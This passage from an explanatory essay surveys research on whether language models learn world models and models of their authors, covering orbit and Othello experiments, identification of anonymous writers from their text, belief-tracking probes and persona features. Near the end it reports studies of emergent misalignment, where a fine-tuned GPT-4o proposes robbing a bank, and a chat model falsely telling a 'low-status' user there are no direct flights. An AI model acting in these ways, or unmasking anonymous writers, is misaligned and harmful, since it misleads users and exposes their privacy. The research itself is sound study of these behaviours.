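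Failing this kind of test does not prove that a network lacks the law. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three 2025 reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's coordinates at 450 times and the force at ten of them. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong. All three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law, so they failed by not recognising that it applied.

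The results for Othello are similarly mixed. On the inductive-bias probe, a transformer trained on Othello moves did no better than an untrained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. The trained network must have learned something useful about the board, even if it did not generalise from the board when given only 100 examples.

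It seemed to generalise partly from which moves were legal, and was more likely to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found a related pattern in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. This helps because a network that treats two such intersections as the same will still predict a legal turn. The taxi network also has an accurate map, so grouping situations by what can come next does not by itself show that a network has no model.

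### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit result to how the coordinates were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any two words, so the network has to learn from examples that they are close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear readout of position from its token representations had an R² of 0.86, which is a poor basis for computing a force that depends on the square of a distance.

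Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to its inputs during training to keep its errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it received.

| Past positions visible | Readout of forces (R²) | Readout of the ellipse's dimensions (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A planet's last two positions and the force on it are enough to determine its next position, and the network given only two positions computed the force. The network given 100 fitted an ellipse to them and continued the curve. It predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

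Another model predicted the same data at least as well as the expected one, and with a long context it was the better choice, so the original failure does not simply mean that the expected model was too hard to learn. In these simulations the planets do not attract one another, so their orbits are ellipses, and Kepler's description contains everything that would help to predict them. It differs from the expected model when something disturbs an orbit or when the task changes, and the training data contained neither.

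(Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and looked for forces with linear probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how the network adapted to a new task. So the later result does not show that the two-position network would have passed the earlier test.)

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using networks fine-tuned to predict forces. Expressing positions relative to one another and adding a training objective about change over time raised the average cosine between predicted and true force directions from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is a clear improvement, but the predictions are still far from matching Newton's law.

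### When similar predictions imply similar representations

Mathematicians have studied how different two networks can be internally when they make nearly the same predictions. They studied models in which the probability of token y after context x is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is a list of numbers that represents the context and g(y) is a list that represents the token. Standard language models have this form at their last layer.

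The results are encouraging when predictions match exactly. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) prove that if two such models give identical probabilities for every context, their representations are the same up to a linear transformation, ignoring the parts that don't affect the output. Under further conditions, certain linear properties then hold in all such models or in none. For example, suppose a straight boundary in one model separates the representations of texts after which it would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those after which it would answer "no". Then every model with the same predictions has such a boundary. The ignored parts can differ in any way, so the theorem doesn't cover facts about an author that never affect a prediction.

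*I Predict Therefore I Am* goes further and connects the representation to the hidden concepts behind the text, but it needs more assumptions:

- The network has reached the true next-token probabilities.
- The tokens' representations are varied enough to span the whole space.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the concepts.
- Certain tokens each change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

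The third assumption is the restrictive one for authors. It fits a writer's native language, which may be obvious from a page of text, but not a motive only weakly evident in the text. In the underlying model, the next token is also independent of the context once the concepts are known. That is true of Anna's coin flips once we know Anna is flipping, but in English the next word depends heavily on the last one, so the "concepts" would have to include the state of the sentence as well as facts about the writer.

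Real networks never match the true probabilities exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show how much depends on that. They prove that two models can be as close as you like in KL divergence while no linear transformation relates their representations. The construction is simple:

1. Give each token a direction in space, and place each context's representation nearest to the direction of the token that follows it.
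2. Make a second model by shuffling the tokens' directions, and move each cluster of contexts along with its token.
3. Lengthen all the token vectors. Both models become more and more certain of the same next token, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero. The context representations stay where they were, and they are still arranged differently.

As a corollary, two models can both have a log loss arbitrarily close to the minimum and still have dissimilar representations, provided that each context in the data has only one possible next token, so that the entropy floor is zero. A little randomness would make the construction harder, since the models would have to agree on the probabilities of several tokens and not just on which is most likely. Irreducible loss may therefore help to constrain what a network represents.

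Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between models that, when small, does guarantee similar representations. It is based on how the logarithms of the probability ratios between tokens vary, so it is sensitive to differences on unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the KL divergence changes by less than 0.00001 nats, but the log ratio changes by almost 7. If two models are within ε of each other on the new distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. But training minimises KL divergence, not this distance. In experiments, image classifiers with similar accuracy sometimes had quite different representations. On artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer on the new distance and to have more similar representations.

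Both models in the construction sort the contexts into the same clusters, and a flexible enough probe could read the same facts from either, so "dissimilar" models need not be missing any information. The theorem shows that we can't infer from low loss that two networks organise that information in the same way, or in a way that people would recognise. It doesn't show that a good predictor might have no information about an author.

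### What was worth learning

Irreducible loss does not explain why any of these networks predicted accurately without the expected model. In each case, either the network had not finished learning, or learning the missing structure would have reduced the training loss by little or nothing.

| Case | Was the network at the floor? | What the missing structure was worth in training |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest paths | Probably close, judging by its routes | Nothing after a detour, and perhaps little elsewhere |
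| Taxi, random walks | No; more training improved it | Very little, since the hard positions were rare |
| Orbits | Close in accuracy; its log loss is unclear | Nothing, once the network could continue an ellipse |
| Nielsen and colleagues' construction | As close as you like | Nothing |

This fits the theory of dropped distinctions, in which a network merges states when separating them would barely improve its predictions of the training text. It supports the fourth step of the objection, that less demanding methods can be enough. But it doesn't support the idea that randomness makes them enough, since planets are perfectly predictable and the network still predicted their orbits without a model of gravity. It is also a problem for Sutskever, because the orbit network compressed its data extremely well but apparently learned the shape of the orbits rather than the process that produced them.

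Models can still learn details that contribute little to the loss, though. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on a hanging object during an earthquake. The finer details of its motion contributed about a hundredth as much to the training signal as the main swing, yet five of the six models reproduced them. Presumably much of what a model needs to reproduce the swing also helps it reproduce the details.

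Whether a text predictor has to model authors therefore depends a lot on whether its training text contains the equivalent of detours. Suppose a politician privately doubts the party's policy but only ever reads out prepared speeches. A predictor can do well on those speeches by learning the party line. The doubts matter for prediction once an interviewer asks an unexpected question, and a predictor trained only on the speeches would do as badly there as the shortest-path network did after a detour. Ordinary writing often includes the equivalent of unexpected questions, because people argue, get corrected, change their minds and explain the same thing to different readers. A large corpus is therefore probably more like the random walks, from which the network did learn the map.

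The orbits suggest a difficulty that may remain even with plenty of varied text. A summary of how people like the writer tend to continue, like the ellipse, may predict as well as a representation of what the writer believes and wants. A language model given thousands of the writer's earlier words is like the network given 100 points of the orbit. The two kinds of model would make different predictions where a belief changes suddenly, for instance when the person who thought the meeting was on Tuesday reads that it is on Thursday. An agent model would change one belief and predict a new set of plans, whereas a summary of the writer's habits would need earlier examples of similar corrections. Since text contains many corrections, a good summary might handle most of them too.

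## Identifying and profiling writers from their text

Nobody can list the author variables for real writers in advance, unlike those for coins and chess players, but researchers can still check which facts about a writer a language model picks up. A famous early example is the sentiment neuron that Sutskever described to Huang.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte in a set of 82 million Amazon reviews. After a month of training, its loss was 1.12 bits per byte. The researchers then fitted simple classifiers to its activations to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A threshold on one unit alone was right for 92.3% of reviews from the film site IMDB, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 units together. The network also used this unit when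 generating text. When the researchers held it at its positive extreme, the network generated reviews in the voice of satisfied customers, and at the negative extreme it generated mostly complaints.

Radford and colleagues thought the network probably learned sentiment because it helps a lot with prediction. That is compatible with a tiny effect on the entropy floor. The reviews average about 460 bytes, and whether the customer was pleased is worth at most one bit, so not being told this costs an ideal predictor at most about 0.002 bits per byte. A network that ignored the customer's mood would lose much more, because it would be surprised by each new complaint in a bad review. (The unit follows the mood from sentence to sentence, so it may represent the tone of the passage more than the customer's settled opinion.)

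### Facts the writer did not state

OpenAI's GPT-4 read a made-up Reddit comment complaining about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested such inferences on 5,814 real comments from 520 Reddit profiles. They asked nine language models for each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models took about a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that people needed. A check for memorised comments found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

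The researchers decided the "right" answers themselves by reading the profiles. They could see which forums the comments came from, which the models could not, and could search the web in the harder cases. The 85% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers about facts those readers could find. It doesn't measure how often a model would be right about a random Reddit user, and none of the eight attributes is a belief or a goal.

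### Naming the writer of a single text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported, in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, and about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel. Piper used a private chat with no stored information about her, had a friend repeat the tests on his computer, and got the same result through Anthropic's API. Her published prompt told the model not to search the web.

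Other writers soon tried it. In *Claude knows who you are* (2026), Stevens cleared his account's custom instructions and removed his name, but Claude still identified him, although he considers himself a very minor internet personality. The LessWrong version, *claude knows who you are*, adds that the model recognised another blogger from part of a post but failed on much shorter extracts. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude recognised from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. It needed fewer words from a eulogy from which she had removed some biographical details. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a similar success with a passage from Tom Chivers's 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

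The better of these tests rule out memorised passages and leaks from the user's account, but the published results may still be skewed towards successes, since a writer whom Claude failed to recognise has less reason to publish. One of Piper's readers also suggested that the model might guess her name more often because she is known for playing this guessing game.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, ran the test on thousands of texts. Each model received one text and had to name the writer without web access, tools or a list of candidates. The largest collection was 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' names were never public, but one of the researchers had been a programme co-chair and could check the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer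 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%.

Success depended heavily on how much of the person's writing the model had probably been trained on. On recent Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the right username 31% of the time overall, 69% for people with over 500 posts in the same forum in the past year, and 2% for people with none. Desai and colleagues also asked the models to rate how familiar each name was. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated most familiar and for none of those by people it rated completely unfamiliar.

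The method used for chess ratings also turns the ICML result into a lower bound on how much a review reveals about its author. If all 3,342 reviewers were equally likely, identifying the reviewer would take 11.7 bits. A guess that is right 55.4% of the time leaves at most 6.2 bits of uncertainty, so a review carries at least 5.5 bits of information about who wrote it.

### Linking accounts

Identifying the person behind an account is a different task, because there may be hundreds of comments to work from. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) first gave web-searching agents summaries of posts by 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and links removed. The agents correctly identified 226 users and misidentified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These users had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, a professional networking site,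 so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

Nobody can tell how much the search engine contributed in an experiment like this, so Lermen and colleagues ran further tests in which the models chose from a fixed pool of accounts. The systems could decline to answer. The table gives the share of people they identified at a stated precision, which is the percentage of their answers that were correct.

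| Task | Kind of system | Candidates | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review favourable? (Radford and colleagues) | Trained only to predict text | 2 answers | 92.3% from one unit | 91.9% for a strong supervised method |
| Eight personal attributes (Staab and colleagues) | Assistants, no web | Varies | 85% | Human judgements served as the answers |
| Who wrote this ICML review? (Desai and colleagues) | Assistant, no web | No list; 3,342 actual reviewers | 55% | Other models, 5% to 49% |
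| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account (Lermen and colleagues) | Several models in sequence, no web | About 89,000 | 45% at 99% precision | 0.1% |
| Same person in different Reddit film forums (Lermen and colleagues) | Several models in sequence, no web | 9,781 | 2.8% at 99% precision | 0% |
| Same Reddit user before and after a one-year gap (Lermen and colleagues) | Several models in sequence, no web | 10,000 | A third at 99% precision | Near 0% |
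| Hacker News user to real name (Lermen and colleagues) | Agent with web search | No list | 67% at 90% precision | None |

In the three tests with fixed pools, the comparison methods matched lists of facts, such as employers, film ratings or the forums a person used. They didn't use writing style, so we can't infer from their near-zero scores how well older authorship attribution methods would have done.

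Only Radford and colleagues' network is a pure text predictor. The other models were trained further as assistants, and many can write out their reasoning before they answer. For Reddit accounts that were only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, more reasoning raised accuracy from 8% to 38%. A base model predicts the next word without first writing out any reasoning. For very familiar accounts, accuracy was about 90% however much the model reasoned, which looks more like immediate recognition. What the models learned about these writers most likely came from training on text prediction, since success follows exposure so closely. But these studies didn't test the base models underlying the assistants, so they are only indirect evidence about what prediction alone produces.

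### Counting "upon"

People have long identified writers without modelling their minds. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, often relies on the most common, unremarkable words. Gwern's *‘stylometry’ directory* lists later work on anonymous emails and forum accounts alongside the classic study, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1963 analysis of the Federalist Papers. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had each been credited with the same twelve of these political essays. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words in his known writing, and Madison about 0.2 times.

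In a disputed essay of 2,000 words, we would expect Hamilton to use "upon" six times on average and Madison 0.4 times. If the word occurs independently at those rates, the probability that it never appears is e^(−6) for Hamilton and e^(−0.4) for Madison. Its absence would therefore multiply the odds that Madison wrote the essay by e^5.6, or about 270, which is about 8 bits of evidence. The true figure is lower because real writers use words in clusters. This is the same running number as in the Anna and Ben example, computed from words instead of flips, and it doesn't represent anything Madison believed about government.

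So naming an author shows author information, the weakest of the three senses of modelling an author. Recent systems use more than common words, though. Lermen and colleagues note that stylometry controls for topic, while their method relies mainly on what people say. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about 34 recent papers on language technology. It named at least one author for 12% of them from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. With the shorter inputs, they asked it for two experts on the problem rather than the author, so the comparison is only approximate.

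Wording still matters a lot in some kinds of text. When the researchers had another model paraphrase a smaller set of private reviews to disguise their style, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For short stories, the paraphrasing model's own accuracy fell only from 19% to 16%.

The models' explanations don't establish which clues they used. Piper called many of Claude's explanations "absolute nonsense". Desai and colleagues found that web sources supported 96% of the checkable claims in a sample of explanations, but even a true fact about a writer may not be what the model used to identify them.

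### A budget of thirty bits

Picking one writer out of a billion takes log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. By the accounting for Anna and Ben, not knowing the writer's name can add at most that much to an ideal predictor's total loss on a document. In a text of 1,000 tokens, this is 0.03 bits per token, or about 1% of the refitted Chinchilla floor of 2.62 bits.

The extra loss from not knowing the writer is often less than the number of bits needed to identify them. If a text narrows a billion equally likely writers down to a thousand but no further, the extra loss is about 20 bits. The remaining 10 bits distinguish people who would have written the same text, so they don't help predict it.

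As with the coins, a predictor that ignores the writer has extra loss on every token, while an ideal predictor has to learn each fact about the writer only once. After the first "colour" in an essay, it expects "favour" and "centre". Suppose that ignoring the writer costs 0.1 bits per token. Compared with a predictor that has the name from the start, the extra losses are:

| Length of text (tokens) | Ignores the writer | Infers the writer as it reads |
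|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 bits | At most 10 bits |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | At most 30 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,000 bits | At most 30 bits |

The loss in the last column belongs to the entropy floor, but training can remove the difference between the two columns.

The figure of 0.1 bits is an assumption, but Piper's column provides a rough check. Suppose a reader starts by giving her one chance in 10,000 and ends with odds of 10 to 1 in her favour. The passage must then be about 100,000 times as probable coming from her as from the other candidates. That is 16.6 bits over 125 words, or 0.13 bits per word. This is a striking case that includes clues from the topic, so author information probably saves fewer bits for the average writer. But even a loss of 0.1 bits per token from ignoring writers would be nearly half of Chinchilla's whole reducible loss under the refit. On these numbers, much of the gain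 from author information would come well before the last small improvements, contrary to the fourth step of the objection.

Most of this gain doesn't require knowing the writer's name. If a predictor has read nothing else by a nurse in Leeds, her name doesn't help it, but it can still use her spelling, job and opinions. A model's failure to name an obscure writer therefore doesn't show that it has learned little about her. When Piper gave Claude messages from a friend with almost no public writing, it wrongly named two other members of the same chat group. It had apparently recognised the friend's social circle.

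When an article ends with a byline, a predictor also has to predict the writer's name. A predictor that can't recognise the writer may lose up to 30 bits on the name, while one that recognises the writer loses almost nothing. This may be partly why language models learn to connect styles with names.

### A test that word counts would fail

Better evidence for an agent model would be a success that stylometry couldn't match. Suppose someone writes two sets of emails about a meeting, one before and one after learning that it has moved to Thursday, and the two sets use nearly the same words. A count of common words would point to the same author for both sets but couldn't distinguish between the sets. A predictor that represents the writer's beliefs should predict different plans in each set, even when no email states the day.

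Desai and colleagues also tested whether Opus 5.5 could imitate specific writers. They gave it only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that person's style, and later asked it who had written them. For 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, it named the intended person from at least one imitation 45% of the time. It never did so for the 149 accounts that were neither familiar nor recognised. So some of the model's information about a writer can shape the text it produces. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and an imitation could pass this test by exaggerating someone's verbal habits without getting any of their opinions right.

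A more direct test would use a base model and new essays by well-known writers. Researchers could put the right name, a wrong name or no name above each essay and compare the loss on every token. If the right name lowered the loss mainly on spelling and favourite phrases, a profile of the writer's style would be enough to explain the improvement. If it also lowered the loss where the writer first takes a side on a new question, the model would have to contain some information about the writer's opinions. Researchers would still need to look inside the network to find out how it represents those opinions.

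## Beliefs, goals and personas inside language models

A model can recognise a writer's prose without representing anything the writer believes or wants. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that, when predicting the next word, language models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people in it. He also claimed that these representations influence the model's predictions, as a person's intentions influence what the person writes. A network that meets both conditions has an agent model.

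He starts from a simple picture of how people write. Someone has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes. A language model has access only to the text, but the text depends on the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. To continue a text arguing that rutabagas are sentient, for example, a model has to predict what else such an author would believe, even though the claim is false and presumably rare in the training data.

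### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tried the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia whose articles are lists of ten propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, who picks propositions at random from the ones they believe. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without labels showing who wrote each one.

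When the network then generated its own articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for A-type articles, it generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text the rest of the time.

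The probe's performance was close to the best possible. If the two sets share no propositions and each proposition is one token, an ideal reader who has seen five propositions guesses that a one-sided article has a one-sided author. This guess is wrong only when an O-type author draws all five from the same set, which an O-type author does with probability 1/16. The reader is therefore right 47 times in 48, or 97.9%.

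On the same assumptions, a predictor that ignores the author loses 10 bits per article predicting which set each proposition comes from, while one that infers the author loses about 4.9. Both also have the same unavoidable loss from predicting which proposition is chosen within the set. Inferring the author's beliefs therefore reduces loss by about half a bit per proposition here, however high the irreducible loss is.

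But "belief" in this experiment is a label with three possible values, much like the running number for Anna and Ben. The network would have done the same if A-type authors were paid to write things they didn't believe. The experiment can't distinguish an agent model from author information, because authors differ only in their beliefs and no one in the encyclopedia has goals.

For evidence from real models, Andreas relied on earlier work, including the sentiment neuron. In one earlier study, he, Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye edited a language model's representation of a beaker to make it empty, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour it out. His evidence about goals came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed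 the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories.

Andreas acknowledges that this evidence is narrow. Real authors don't list facts at random, and their beliefs are too complicated to write down as a set of propositions. He opens with a model that wrote of never having eaten grilled cheese before a mother's death, then wrote that she had always made it. He suggests several causes for such failures. Networks trained without labels for a hidden variable often learn the wrong one, the models of the time could read only a few thousand tokens, and a network of fixed depth can't run the open-ended search that planning may require. His sample texts also came from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so they aren't clean evidence of what training on prediction alone produces.

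### What a character knows

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave stories to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was true.

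Using probes, the researchers could decode what was true from many attention heads. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. The researchers then shifted the activations along the directions the probes had found and asked the model about the characters' beliefs. They repeated this with DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat.

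| Correct answers | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, pushed towards "the character thinks so" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, pushed towards "the character thinks so, but it's false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, pushed towards "the character thinks so" | 73% | 50% | 42% |
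| DeepSeek, pushed towards "the character thinks so, but it's false" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Critics of probing point out that a probe can find information the model never uses, and the second row seems to be an example. The direction for the character's belief was readable, but pushing activations along it hardly changed Mistral's answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the truth masked its effect. Pushing along the direction that separates the character's belief from the truth did change the answers, while random directions had almost no effect, so Mistral apparently uses some related information.

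I would put much less weight on the DeepSeek result.

The model got more of the false-belief stories right but fewer of the true-belief ones, and the share it got right in both versions rose by only one percentage point. The intervention may just have made the model favour whichever answer differed from reality.

### How a chat model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the computation itself, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model with 80 layers. In their stories, two people each fill a container. Say Bob fills his with beer, then Carla fills hers with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes hers contains. The model answers in four steps:

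1. It labels each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind (layers 20 to 34).
2. It copies the labels for the person and the container to the drink, so that "coffee" carries the labels of Carla and her container (layers 33 to 38).
3. At the end of the question, it looks for the drink whose labels match the person and container in the question, and retrieves "second drink" (layers 34 to 52).
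4. It uses that label to fetch the word "coffee" (layers 52 to 56).

The researchers tested this by copying activations from a new story into the original. The new story had Carla first and Bob second, with different drinks, and its correct answer was "tea". When they copied the final token's activations from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them from between layers 34 and 52, it consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activations at that stage hold only the label "first drink", because Carla's drink came first in the new story and beer came first in the original.

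This is stronger evidence that the model uses the information than pushing activations along a probe's direction, because the model itself produces the copied activations and the hypothesis had predicted a surprising answer.

A similar mechanism handles sentences about who can see whom. Copying the activations for such a sentence from a story in which the character could see the other's actions changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink. Prakash and colleagues think a model learns to store labelled information because any of it might be needed later in the text. Othello-GPT's representation of squares that matter only for later moves has a similar explanation.

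Sceptics also object that models solve belief tasks by shortcuts. Some compare the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Mistral's unaided scores support this objection. It scored 33% on a question with two options, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it mostly answered with what was true in the story, regardless of what the character had seen. GPT-4, a much stronger model from the same period, got both versions of a story right 97% of the time when it had to infer a belief from what the character saw, but only 40% of the time when it had to infer the belief from what the character did.

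Prakash and colleagues reply that they found a systematic procedure, which they also observed in the type of story Zhu and colleagues used. However, they studied only questions that the model had answered correctly, and their prompt told it to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware of something. The procedure also does little more than store and retrieve information. It may still count as a model, since Othello-GPT built a nearly perfect representation of the board from cruder parts, but the stored information doesn't include goals.

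A harder problem for Sutskever's argument is that a character isn't the author. The beer and coffee stories came from a template, which has no beliefs. Their narrator also tells the reader what happened and who saw it. A real writer who wrongly thinks a meeting is on Tuesday just writes as if it were, and the predictor has to notice the conflict with an earlier email. The same mechanism could plausibly work for authors, because in an email thread every writer is also a character in everyone else's messages, but neither experiment tests this.

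### The user as author

A chatbot's user writes part of the text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. They trained the probes on conversations that language models had generated for invented users of each kind.

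They trained two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence in which the chatbot was about to state the user's attribute, and used the activations at the end of that sentence. For the "control" probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message. They then pushed the activations towards opposite values, such as high and low status, and had GPT-4 judge which answer was meant for which user.

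| | Accuracy on new invented conversations | Successful interventions, out of 30 questions per attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading probes | 94–98% | 80–93% |
| Control probes | 91–96% | 93–100% |

The probes that read the attributes slightly better were worse at changing the answers, so a probe's accuracy isn't a good guide to what a model uses. The control probes also show that the information was present in the model before anyone prompted it to state it. Some effects were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

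In a trial with 19 people, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. One man complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. That reading was wrong about his gender but accurately reflected the model's classification. All four attributes are information about the author, but none is a belief or a goal.

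### Truthful authors as a group

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that models also learn what groups of authors have in common. Nobody labels training text as true or false, yet other researchers had found that they could often tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. To explain this, Joshi and colleagues suggested that reliable sources resemble one another in style and in many of their beliefs. A model could then represent a "truthful persona" and infer from a text whether its author fits it.

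The first experiment tested Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA. A probe using only the model's activations for the question predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall, which is better than chance but modest. Fine-tuning had larger effects. Training on truthful answers to other questions raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful ones lowered it to 10%. Human judges found the same pattern, with lower figures.

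On a separate set of 83 common misconceptions, untruthful training lowered the score from 54% to 31%, but truthful training raised it only to 59%, a gain within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, which may explain part of the large gain there.

Their second test used arithmetic. Each made-up operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, so "3 op 2" could equal 5 or 1. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20%. Every equation started with its agent's name. The researchers trained small transformers on seven agents and four operators, but four of the agents never appeared with the fourth operator.

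In one version of the data, two of the other three agents were truthful on every operator and the third was always untruthful. The network then gave the true answer on the fourth operator for an agent who had been truthful on the first three, and the false answer for an agent who had been untruthful on them. In another version, each of the three agents was truthful on a different pair of operators. There was no clear pattern, and the network favoured the false answer even for the most truthful agent.

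The network could have reached the same log loss without grouping the agents, by separately storing each of the 24 combinations of agent and operator in the training data. Grouping made a difference only for combinations not in the training data. Perhaps grouping was a more compact way to store the same facts, as Sutskever's argument requires. But the network was given each agent's name, whereas a language model has to infer its author from the text.

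Whichever agent was "writing", probes on the last layer also recovered the true answer 92–100% of the time and the false one 79–96%, well above the rates for answers to an unrelated operation. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent. A simulation of an honest person doing a sum would not need the false answer, so this counts against author simulation, although it is consistent with the network modeling what different agents believe.

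### Personas after further training

Fine-tuning a chat model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

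They compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features that they had trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. Ten features had the most control over the misbehaviour. Several of these concerned sarcasm. Another, which they named "toxic persona", was most active in pre-training text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misbehaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed it. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misbehaviour.

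Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned such personas during pre-training, and that fine-tuning strengthens them because they make the bad answers more probable, which reduces the loss. One persona helps with all 6,000 examples, whereas learning a single wrong answer helps with only one. This is a real example of the possibility that made the detective novel hard to judge, that a general ability can be worth learning because it helps predict many texts, even if no single text would justify it.

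In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic turned this into a general account of chatbots. On their view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. If a malicious programmer is nine times as likely as an honest one to write insecure code unasked, each example of such code multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by nine, as heads did for Anna. If the user asks for insecure code, both programmers would write it, so the odds hardly change. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader misbehaviour.

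Marks and colleagues draw on two lines of work on activations:

- **Persona vectors.** As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains, researchers collect activations from responses that show a trait and from responses that don't, and subtract one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues found vectors of this kind for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both prompts and fine-tuning shifted models along them.
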